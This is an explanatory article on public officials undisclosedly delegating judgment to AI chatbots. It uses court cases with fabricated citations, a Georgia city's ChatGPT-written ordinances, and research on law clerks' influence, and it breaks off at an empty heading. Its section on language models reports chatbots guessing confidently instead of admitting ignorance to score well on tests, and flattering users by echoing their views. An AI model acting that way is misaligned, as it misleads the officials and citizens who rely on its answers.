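# Undisclosed delegation of judgment from public officials to AI advisers

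## What it means to delegate a judgment without saying so

Public officials rarely work alone. Judges have law clerks who research and draft for them, legislators get bills from staff and lobbyists, and ministers sign papers that civil servants have written. In recent years many officials have also turned to AI systems for the same kinds of help, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All of these are advisers, meaning people or systems that give an official research, drafts or recommendations but have no authority to decide. The official holds public power in their own name.

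Public officials routinely take help from advisers, and it often improves their decisions. It becomes a problem when an adviser settles a question that was the official's to decide and the people bound by the decision do not know. An evicted tenant will assume that the judge named on the court's order weighed her evidence. If a clerk or a chatbot weighed it instead, she cannot tell from the order.

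### Tasks and judgments

A task has an answer that another competent person can check, as with finding a case by its name, correcting grammar or adding up unpaid rent. A judgment is the part of a decision that weighs facts, values or legal arguments and could reasonably have gone another way, such as which of two witnesses to believe or whom a new law should burden. Two careful judges can hear the same witnesses and disagree, and no one can look up which of them was right. The public has given such questions to a particular person, by election or appointment, and expects that person's answer.

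Delegating a judgment means letting an adviser settle it. An official can do this on purpose, by asking a clerk whom to believe and accepting the reply, or without noticing, by adopting an answer without assessing it independently. The answer may well be right, since an experienced clerk may read witnesses better than a tired judge does, but the official has still delegated the judgment.

Several authorities have tried to write rules based on this distinction, and they draw the line in different places. New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), describes a court policy that treats AI as an assistive tool and never as a substitute for human judgment. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports the committee's ethical advice that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The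 Kerala High Court in India is stricter. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), its July 2025 policy bars district judges from using text-generating tools for decisions or legal reasoning, but allows them to use the tools for administration and translation if they verify the results. The European Union's AI Act covers even the early stages of the work, because it classes any system meant to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law as high-risk.

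New York's formula is the easiest to remember, but it is probably the hardest to apply because writing out the reasons for a decision involves choosing them.

### A ladder of uses

Engineers met a similar problem earlier. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and pointed out that automation changes what the human operator does as well as replacing some of it. An official's work with an adviser is nearly all text, and finer steps suit it better:

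1. **Search.** The adviser finds statutes, precedents, documents or facts.
2. **Summary.** The adviser condenses material that the official would otherwise read in full.
3. **Language editing.** The adviser corrects or polishes text that the official wrote.
4. **First draft of reasons.** The adviser writes the explanation for the decision and the official revises it.
5. **Recommendation.** The adviser proposes the outcome.
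6. **Adoption unread.** The official issues the adviser's output without reading it.

The steps are ordered by how close the adviser's output comes to being the decision itself. This order is only a rough guide to how much judgment the official has delegated, as an invented case will show.

A landlord asks a court to evict a tenant who owes three months' rent. The file runs to 140 pages. The tenant admits she stopped paying, but says the heating had failed, she reported it by text message on 3 November, and the landlord did nothing for seven weeks. The landlord says no message arrived. Under the statute (also invented), the court may refuse an eviction if the tenant gave notice of a serious defect and the landlord did not repair it within a reasonable time. Adding up the arrears is a task, but deciding whether to believe the tenant about the message and whether seven weeks without heating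 in winter was too long are judgments.

Suppose the judge first asks an adviser to find precedents on "reasonable time". The adviser returns four, and in all four the tenant lost. It omits a fifth, in which the judge's own appeal court held that six weeks was too long. The judge then honestly weighs a lopsided set of precedents. Williams cites a New York judge who sees it as a major problem that AI-generated filings overlook the appellate rulings that bind the court, and who calls this "jurisdictional slippage". The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges in England and Wales against using AI to find new information that they cannot verify, but accepts using it as a reminder of material they would recognise as correct.

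A request to a chatbot can look like a search and still concern a judgment. The judge might ask what people ordinarily mean by "serious defect". *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) treats this as using a model as a language resource, much as a judge might consult a large database of texts to see how people use a word. It distinguishes this from asking a model what the drafters would have wanted on a point the text doesn't address. If the eviction depends on the meaning of the phrase, both requests concern a judgment.

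Next, the judge asks the AI adviser to summarize the 140-page file in two pages. The summary includes the statements that the tenant stopped paying in November, that she claims to have reported a heating fault, and that the landlord has no record of a message. Each statement is accurate, but the summary omits page 87, a photograph of the tenant's phone that shows the message marked as delivered. The judge reads the summary, disbelieves the tenant, orders the eviction and writes the reasons personally. The adviser made no recommendation, but leaving out page 87 settled whom the judge would believe.

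Checking the summary would not have helped much. Williams, writing about lawyers' filings, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or material fact. A reader can look up a citation, but nothing in the output shows that a fact is missing, so the only way to find the omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to save. The UK Judiciary lists summarising among the potentially useful tasks for AI, but also requires judges always to read the underlying documents. A judge can do both, using the summary as a guide to the file or a reminder of it, but a judge with a full day's list then loses much of the time the summary was meant to save.

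Language editing comes higher on the ladder and usually involves less judgment, but it can change a finding. The judge writes "I am not persuaded that the message arrived", and the edited version says "The message did not arrive". The original means that the tenant failed to prove her point, while the edited version is a finding against her that the landlord could quote in a later dispute. Most edits don't change the meaning like this, and a judge who wrote the original can quickly spot one that does.

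When an AI adviser writes the first draft of a judge's reasons, whether the judge has delegated the judgment depends largely on what the judge did beforehand. A judge who has read the file can tell the adviser to write that the tenant did send the message but that seven weeks was reasonable, since the spare part was out of stock. In that case, the judge has still made the judgment. A judge who hands over the file with only the word "evict" leaves the adviser to choose the ground. That choice matters to the tenant, who may lose because the repair took a reasonable time or because the court found her untruthful. *Generative Gap Filling* predicts that some judges will have models draft their decisions, but it does not recommend the practice and says that its own experiments would not support it.

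An AI adviser's recommendation can be harmless when a judge has already reached a view and treats it as a second opinion. A judge who has not reached a view shifts, without noticing, from deciding what should happen to checking whether anything is wrong with the recommendation. A judge who signs the adviser's output unread delegates every judgment in the case, including any the judge never knew it contained.

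The test at each step is whether the official did enough independent work to have decided differently. The same test applies in politics, where a legislator who has a model condense 4,000 public comments on a rent bill may vote on a distorted picture of them if the landlords' comments were longer and better organised than the tenants'.

### What a language model is

Everything in the eviction case could happen with a human clerk, but a chatbot produces its answers differently. It runs on a language model, an AI system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model composes a reply by repeating that prediction. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence cautions that this process aims to imitate human writing rather than locate information. Many products now search the web or a legal database before they reply, which reduces the problem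 but does not remove it.

False statements produced by a language model are usually called "hallucinations". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from a mass of text. It can pick up the patterns of spelling, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would mislabel statements as valid or invalid. In this sense, generating true statements is harder than telling true ones from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even when the text contains no errors. The result does not depend on next-word prediction, so calling a chatbot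 "only autocomplete" does not explain these errors. A model seems likely to make similar errors about obscure rulings of a local housing court.

Later training reduces these errors, but the tests developers use to measure progress reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that can answer 70 questions out of 100, and would guess right on one in five of the rest, scores 70 if it abstains on those 30. If it guesses, it scores 76 but also produces 24 confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

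Much more capable models still do this. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second of all models for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. Yet when the model, at its highest effort setting, could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting that it did not know.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a further source of error. Developers adjust models according to human ratings, and raters prefer replies that agree with them. If a judge mentions that the tenant seemed evasive while asking for an analysis, the model may repeat that impression in more polished language. The quality of the writing doesn't help the judge tell good answers from bad, since an invented precedent includes parties, a court and a year, just as a real one does.

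### Principals, agents and accountability

Anyone who hands work to someone else faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. The agent, who does the work, knows more about how it went than the principal, who assigned it, and may not want quite the same thing. For example, a homeowner cannot easily tell whether the roofer replaced the rotten boards. The problem gets worse as the principal sees less of the work and has fewer ways to penalise bad work.

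Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of theirs to civil servants. Each group answers to the one that gave it power. An adviser adds a link, and if the official doesn't disclose the adviser, the people further up the chain cannot ask about that link. A language model's training is enough to make its output differ from what a judge using it would have chosen, even if the model wants nothing. The judge also cannot discipline the model as they could a careless clerk.

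People often use "accountability" as loose praise for decent government. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can hold an official to account. A hidden adviser can disturb the mechanism. In the 2007 article, Bovens defines this mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

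In the eviction case, the judge is the actor, an appeal court is one forum, and the written reasons are the explanation. The appeal judges question the judge indirectly, by examining those reasons and pressing the lawyers about them, and may overturn the order as a consequence. For a minister, the forum is parliament and the consequence may be resignation. Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of consequences. He denies that transparency alone is enough, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. If every order ended with the line "prepared with AI assistance", the tenant would have something to ask about, but nobody would have to answer her.

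Officials answer to several forums at once, each wanting different information, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Disclosure therefore also has several audiences: superiors (such as a presiding judge, a court administration or a party leader), co-deciders (the other judges on a panel, or fellow legislators), the parties to a case, and the public. An official can inform one of these audiences without informing the rest. If three judges hear the eviction and one of them prepares the draft with a chatbot, the court's administrators may know this while the other two judges assume the finding on the text message is their colleague's own reading of the file.

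Official policy can produce the same split. The UK Judiciary tells judges to discuss AI use with their clerks and assistants, but says they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence explains that judges in New York may use only generative AI programs approved by the court system's technology division. Approval means that a program is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task, so the administration can know which tools judges have without knowing how any judge used them.

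A use of AI is undisclosed to a person who is entitled to question the decision but has not learned that AI was used. This need not involve dishonesty. A judge in England could follow the guidance fully, read page 87, and never tell the tenant that a model had summarised the file. The public record could be exactly the same if the judge had skipped page 87.

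## What is known about officials' use of AI

When officials use AI well and do not disclose it, their use does not appear in the public record, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of officials about their own use and from exposed incidents. The surveys probably undercount use, because officials forget or prefer not to say. The incidents overrepresent failures, because an invented precedent in a court order attracts more attention than an accurate summary.

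Even when a chatbot clearly wrote a passage, the official may not have delegated a judgment to it. Few known cases show both that the chatbot's output determined the official's judgment and that the official did not assess that output independently.

### What federal judges report

The best figures on judges come from a United States survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The team, most of them at Northwestern University, drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 federal judges then serving, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges sampled in proportion to their numbers. (Magistrate judges handle preliminary matters and many smaller cases for the district courts.) The researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 replies.

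More than 60% of these judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. They preferred the AI features of legal databases they already knew, such as Westlaw, to general chatbots, although 28.6% had tried ChatGPT for work. Most of the uses they reported belong on the lower rungs of the ladder:

| Reported use | Nearest rung | Share of judges |
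|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Search | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | Search or summary | 15.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | Language editing | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | First draft of reasons | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | Recommendation | 4.5% |
| Making decisions | Recommendation or adoption unread | 1.8% |

The 1.8% in this table represents two judges. The questionnaire listed "make decisions" without defining it, so those two answers might refer to rulings or to something as minor as scheduling. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that few federal judges use AI on the text of their orders.

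The true figures are probably higher. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had just said that they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges contradicted themselves, including three who had reported using a tool every week. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight or to how rarely most of these judges use AI. Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the researchers chose not to define the term. One judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who uses them.

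The judges also reported somewhat more use among their staff, with 39.8% saying that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Some said they did not know. A judge whose clerk uses a chatbot without mentioning it will honestly report that the chambers use none, and the researchers expect such under-reporting to be more common than over-reporting.

A third of the judges permit AI use in their chambers, including 7.4% who encourage it. Another 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. In their comments, judges in nearly every category allowed research but not drafting. One explained, "We make the decision. We write the opinions." The categories are loose, since one judge who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while another with "no official policy" forbids staff to draft court documents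 with it.

Some judges knew of AI errors that showed why checking matters. One judge's clerk wrote a memo without AI and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the same question. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

With 112 replies, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which doesn't account for the possibility that judges with something to hide did not answer. The survey is close to useless for appeals judges, because only six replied, which puts the margin at 39 points. Appeals judges' rulings bind the other federal courts in their region, and almost nothing systematic is known about how these judges use AI.

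By 2024, several judges of the Superior Court of Québec in Canada were using AI tools "personally, without institutional oversight", according to the summary of the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court then ran an open trial with 22 volunteers, who used AI tools for revising text, translation and legal research but not for the final drafting of judgments. Before the trial, it asked 13 of them about their earlier use of AI. Four had used it regularly, five occasionally, three rarely and one never, according to the full report. People who volunteer for an AI trial are not typical judges, but their answers confirm that some judges were using AI before the court began to supervise it.

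### Court decisions with invented contents

Two American cases came to light in the same week of July 2025. In New Jersey, the federal judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company then pointed out in a letter to him that his opinion contained made-up quotations and misreported the outcomes of several earlier cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

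Neals explained himself in October in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Neals had previously told staff about his ban on AI only orally, and he now put it in writing. The intern used AI only for search, the lowest level of use, but the results ended up in the court's reasons. The parties did not know about it and, by his account, neither did Neals. The case is therefore a poor example of a judge choosing to delegate, but it shows that a judge can issue AI-generated errors as findings of the court while believing that the chambers use no AI.

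The other case, in Mississippi, has gone much further. Teachers, students and organisations had sued to stop House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

Much of what the order cited did not exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) recounts from the later appeal ruling that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties. The order relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record, and attributed to the statute four phrases, including "critical race theory", that are not in its text. It also stated, with no evidence, that three institutions had already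 cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version dated 20 July. When the state asked it to restore the original, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". A copy remains public only because the state attached it to a later motion.

The judge did not explain the errors for three months. In October Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him listing them and asking about AI. In reply, Wingate (2025) disclosed that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Wingate wrote that someone had posted an early draft by mistake. Chambers staff would normally have reviewed it several times and checked its citations first. A second clerk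 now reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version.

Wingate also defended the word "clerical", saying he meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information and that the core legal reasoning and the outcome were sound. The word fits a misspelt name, but it is hard to accept for some of the errors. Any judgment about a statute's legality begins with what the statute says, and the claim about cancelled programmes bears on whether the plaintiffs faced harm urgent enough to justify a restraining order.

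The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a ruling that does not exist, so the mistaken posting does not explain every error. Mississippi Today, a local news outlet, had questioned that citation in July 2025, but Wingate's October letter did not mention it.

By then Wingate had replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit lasts, and the state had appealed. At the hearing, a judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel cancelled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case. It did not decide whether the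 law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

Judge Jerry Smith's opinion is scathing. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) quotes his complaint that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. The remark is sarcastic, but the difficulty is real, since Smith could not tell from the orders whose reasoning he was reviewing. Only one colleague joined that part of the opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result.

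The majority based its decision on both the fabrications and its finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, a mistake people also make without AI. The decision lets the state enforce the law against the plaintiffs again while a new judge starts on the case.

Of the court cases, this one comes closest to proven delegation. Wingate signed a text that an AI tool had helped to write and that had skipped his chambers' review, which places the case at or near the top rung. It is not clear from his letter whether he had read the text. But he blocked the law again after the errors were known, so the decision to block it was probably his own. He delegated the factual and legal account that was supposed to justify that decision.

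Lawyers, by contrast, can be fined for doing the same thing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief drafted largely by AI without verifying it (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The court also held against her that she was less than frank when asked about her use of AI.

The facts are much less certain in Quebec. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Superior Court judgment referred to case law that does not exist. The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was worth more than $120 million, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, so the case cannot be assigned a rung. If AI was involved, the parties were the people who were not told. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts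 say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode added urgency to guidelines that Quebec's courts were already preparing.

A second Quebec case has reached a result, but it involves an arbitrator, who is a private decision-maker, rather than a judge. In August 2025 Michel Jeanniot decided a dispute between care providers and a health authority in the authority's favour. On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court annulled his award because it cited court decisions that did not exist, and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) attributes the citations to an AI tool. The University of Ottawa, whose professor Karen Eltis influenced the ruling, reports only that the false references suggested possible AI use. This difference did not affect the outcome, so a losing party who can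 show that cited decisions do not exist may not need to prove where they came from.

A trial judge in Vijayawada, India, also relied on rulings that an AI tool had invented, in a property dispute, according to Metodo Viral's *India's Supreme Court pushes back on fake AI-generated rulings*. As in New Jersey, the errors came from a search that the parties had not been told about. India's Supreme Court took up the matter as one of public interest.

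Other judges have disclosed their use of AI from the start. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide who should pay for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether such a child is exempt from fees for therapy, and printed the answers in his ruling. He came closer to asking for a recommendation than the New Jersey intern is known to have done, but the parties could read what he had asked and challenge the answers on appeal.

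Suspicions about officials' use of AI can also go beyond the evidence. In 2026 a Fifth Circuit judge hinted in a footnote to a published opinion that District Judge Rodriguez had improperly used AI to decide an election case. The article she cited did not support this, according to *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* (2026), a commentary on Jetstream Security's website.

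### The city manager of Kingsland

The most detailed evidence in politics comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Lee Spell, the city manager since 2014, answered a public records request by handing over his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. The reporter Steven Hsieh analysed it in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The records give outsiders a rare chance to compare what an official asked for with what became law.

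In December 2025 Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that another Georgia county, DeKalb, had been considering, and gave them to ChatGPT. On 23 December he typed, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It ended up writing and editing most of the document, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

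Spell submitted the ordinance under his own name, and the council passed it on 9 March 2026 by three votes to none, with one member absent. Before the vote, one councillor said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that." Spell did not tell the council before its votes that AI had written the texts, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings.

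Soon afterwards, a landowner asked to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park with room for data centres, and residents objected. They also learned that Spell had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires for a zoning change (Wilkins 2026, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*). Spell used ChatGPT again to help with his emails to the residents, and in one prompt he wrote, "Reword this without sound like we broke the law."

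By May the city was considering suspending the ordinance for 90 days. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes a public notice in which the city manager apologised and the city conceded that "more work needs to be done", including on how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules. The council later rescinded the ordinance. According to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026), the text referred to a zoning district that Kingsland reportedly does not have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees in the ordinance and called another a mistake.

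These errors are the best evidence that Spell delegated judgments as well as typing. How much noise a data centre may make and what it pays for water are choices about who bears the burden of having one nearby. Some of those choices came from DeKalb's drafters and others from the model. Anyone in Kingsland who had weighed them would probably have asked the water superintendent about the fees. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it meets his needs without editing. Some review may well have taken place, but it missed the reference to a district that was not on the city's map.

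In the other transcripts, ChatGPT wrote the city's policy under Title VI, the federal ban on discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, from a single prompt. The council adopted it four days later with only the contact details changed. ChatGPT generated a policy on accommodating pregnant workers in about 15 seconds, and some sessions lasted three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. The speed shows that Spell did little work on the text, but there may have been little to decide. Policies of this sort repeat what federal law already requires, and a human drafter in a small city would probably have copied them from a neighbouring one.

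An official can use AI to mislead the public without delegating any judgment to it. When Spell wrote the notorious email prompt, he had already decided what he wanted residents to think, and he asked the chatbot for the wording. He remained fully in charge, so this was language editing, a low rung on the ladder, rather than delegation.

Spell also had an understandable reason to use ChatGPT. Kingsland has a small staff, and he often does work that would otherwise fall to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and spend more time in the field. Without it, the city might have copied DeKalb's rules with the name changed or had no rules when the landowner applied. The councillors could have accepted the use of ChatGPT for these reasons if they had known about it, but they had no way to tell that the polished text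 needed more scrutiny than a lawyer's draft would have.

### Other politicians and their staff

Kingsland is unusual mainly because so much of its record is public. More than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup polling cited by Transformer. That figure covers all public jobs, few of which involve making decisions in one's own name. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local government at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

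Chat logs from cities in Washington state show that local officials used ChatGPT for policy documents, talking points, responses to audit recommendations and replies to constituents' emails, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the investigation, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. Sanford (2025), the article of the same title, opens with a letter that Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, sent to a state department in support of a grant for the Lummi Nation, praising the nation's "deep commitment to the well-being of its members".

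Most of this is first drafting, and much of it involves little judgment. A letter of support is an awkward case because its value depends on the sender meaning it. The department reading it would want to know that the mayor backed the application, and would care less who worded the letter, unless it took the wording as a sign of how well she knew the applicant.

The best-known example of deliberate concealment is from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT to write a proposal that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He presented the text to his colleagues unchanged, without telling them where it came from (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*). The council passed it, and the following week Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written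 it.

Rosário adopted the whole draft but delegated less than Spell did, because he had chosen the policy himself and it was narrow enough for him to see whether the text achieved it. The other councillors could read the proposal and vote it down, but they lost the chance to ask who had thought through the wording. That matters little for a rule about water meters but would matter a lot for a tax code.

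One use of AI in the US Congress became known to other members and the public only by accident. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed an amendment to the 2026 defence bill, and its public summary included advice from the chatbot Claude that someone had pasted in with the text. Wilkins attributes the use to Luna, although members of Congress commonly leave such summaries to aides. Evidently nobody read the summary carefully before submitting it. The leftover text does not show whether Claude had any part in deciding what the amendment should do, so the use is most safely described as help with drafting or editing.

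Officials sometimes object to their colleagues' use of AI. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, Dana Barrett and Marvin Arrington Jr., argued over AI before a meeting in September 2026. According to one commissioner, AI had wholly or partly drafted some of the agenda items. Drafting is again the most likely level of delegation. Unlike Kingsland's councillors, the commissioners knew when they met that AI use was in question.

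Some politicians disclose that they use AI. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, California, has his aides ask ChatGPT for talking points before public events, and it helped draft the city's $5.6 billion budget, according to The Star's *ChatGPT helps prepare this mayor's talking points* (2025). Mahan is open about this because he wants a thousand city workers to use AI too. Residents therefore know that a chatbot helped draft the budget and can ask the mayor about it. They would still have to ask which parts it helped with, because getting help with talking points for a ribbon-cutting is very different from getting help choosing between libraries and road repairs.

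In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often consulted ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His questions fall between searching for information and asking for a recommendation, and asking them is a sensible habit if he already holds a view. But he described the practice only in general terms, so no one outside his office can tell which decisions it affected or whether an answer ever changed his mind.

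President Donald Trump has refused to say how he uses AI. The public therefore cannot tell whether he delegates judgment to it, or how much, and his refusal is not evidence that he uses it at all.

Several legislatures and governments have openly adopted AI tools. In July 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented a set of tools that includes one for writing amendments, and in September the US House of Representatives announced that it would give members and staff access to Microsoft's Copilot. The United Arab Emirates went further that year and created a cabinet office to use AI in drafting and revising its laws. Voters in these countries can find out that their lawmakers have such tools, but they would still have to ask the member who proposed a particular clause whether it came from one.

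## How law clerks influence judges

Since the 1950s, scholars and former clerks have argued about how much law clerks influence judges. They can now test their arguments against decades of votes and retired judges' private papers. Clerks do much of the work that some judges have begun to give to AI. The parties know the judge has clerks but rarely learn what a clerk did in their case.

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, which is an unusual court. Its nine justices choose which cases to hear. Each usually has four clerks, nearly all recent law graduates who stay for a single year. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) report in *Judicial Ghostwriting* that the court receives more than 7,000 requests for review a year, of which the justices closely examine perhaps 60 to 80.

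Suppose the tenant in the eviction case loses again on appeal and takes her case to a court that works like the Supreme Court. A clerk could affect the result at almost every step.

### Screening

A clerk would probably be the first person to read the tenant's request. In 1972 the Supreme Court set up a "cert pool", named after certiorari, the legal term for this kind of review. One clerk reads each request and writes a memo with a recommendation for all the justices in the pool. A few justices, including John Paul Stevens and later Samuel Alito, have stayed out of it, so their own chambers read the requests separately. Palmer reports in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* that Kenneth Starr, a former clerk who later argued for the government before the Court, complained that the justices had given clerks too much power over which cases the Court hears.

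William Rehnquist had a similar worry before the pool existed. In 1957, not long after clerking at the Court, he wrote in a news magazine that poor research and "unconscious slanting" in clerks' memos might influence which cases the Court took. Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, explain that he thought most clerks were liberal and most justices conservative, so slanted memos would pull the Court to the left. He did not have the same worry about how the Court decided the cases it took, because he thought it absurd that an eminent lawyer would abandon settled convictions on a recent graduate's word.

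Several former clerks, including Alexander Bickel and William Rogers, quickly replied that clerks' work did not decide the result. John Frank recalled that Hugo Black made about a thousand decisions during Frank's year as his clerk, and that Frank had "precisely no influence on any of them". Such testimony is weak evidence either way, because a clerk may never learn that a fact he left out of a memo would have changed a vote, and other former clerks have reason to exaggerate their importance.

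Rehnquist was right about the clerks' politics. Peppers and Zorn asked former clerks which party they had felt closer to while at the Court, and 397 of the 532 who answered chose the Democrats. It is harder to show that their politics affected which cases the Court chose to hear.

The simplest way to measure clerks' influence is to count how often justices agree with their memos. *Advice from the Bench (Memo)* (Johnson, Stras and Black, 2014) recounts an earlier study by Stras that found agreement above 98% over four of the Court's terms. That figure is weak evidence of influence, because most requests are hopeless and any competent reader would recommend refusing them. When the clerk recommended hearing the case, agreement fell to just under 70%. Even that agreement might not reflect influence, since a good clerk recommends the cases the justices would have picked anyway.

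Black and Boyd (2012), in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, tried to separate clerks' influence on justices from simple agreement between them. They used the papers of Justice Harry Blackmun, who had kept the pool memos even for cases the Court refused. From 305 requests for review and more than 2,000 votes, they estimated how each justice would have been inclined to vote without the clerk's advice. A clerk's influence on a vote depended on how strong the request was, whether the clerk recommended hearing or refusing the case, and how close the clerk was to the justice ideologically. Justices were less willing to follow advice to hear a case if it came from an ideologically distant colleague's clerk.

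*Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014), a follow-up on the 1986 to 1993 terms, confirmed this. It also found that justices were more likely to follow a recommendation when it fitted the other information in the memo.

So the justices compared each memo's recommendation with the facts in the memo rather than simply following it. They also allowed for its source, which they could do only because they knew whose clerk had written it. They would miss any fact the memo left out unless they or their own clerks read the request itself. Black and Boyd conclude that a clerk could change the decision in a close case. If the clerk thought the tenant's dispute was only about one missing text message, the Court would probably refuse to hear her, and it rarely gives reasons for refusing.

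In 1996, a decade after becoming chief justice, Rehnquist was still trying to enforce the random assignment of requests to clerks. According to Peppers and Zorn, he complained in a memo that clerks were not respecting the system, which was meant to keep politically charged cases from regularly reaching clerks with a stake in the outcome.

### The bench memo and the hearing

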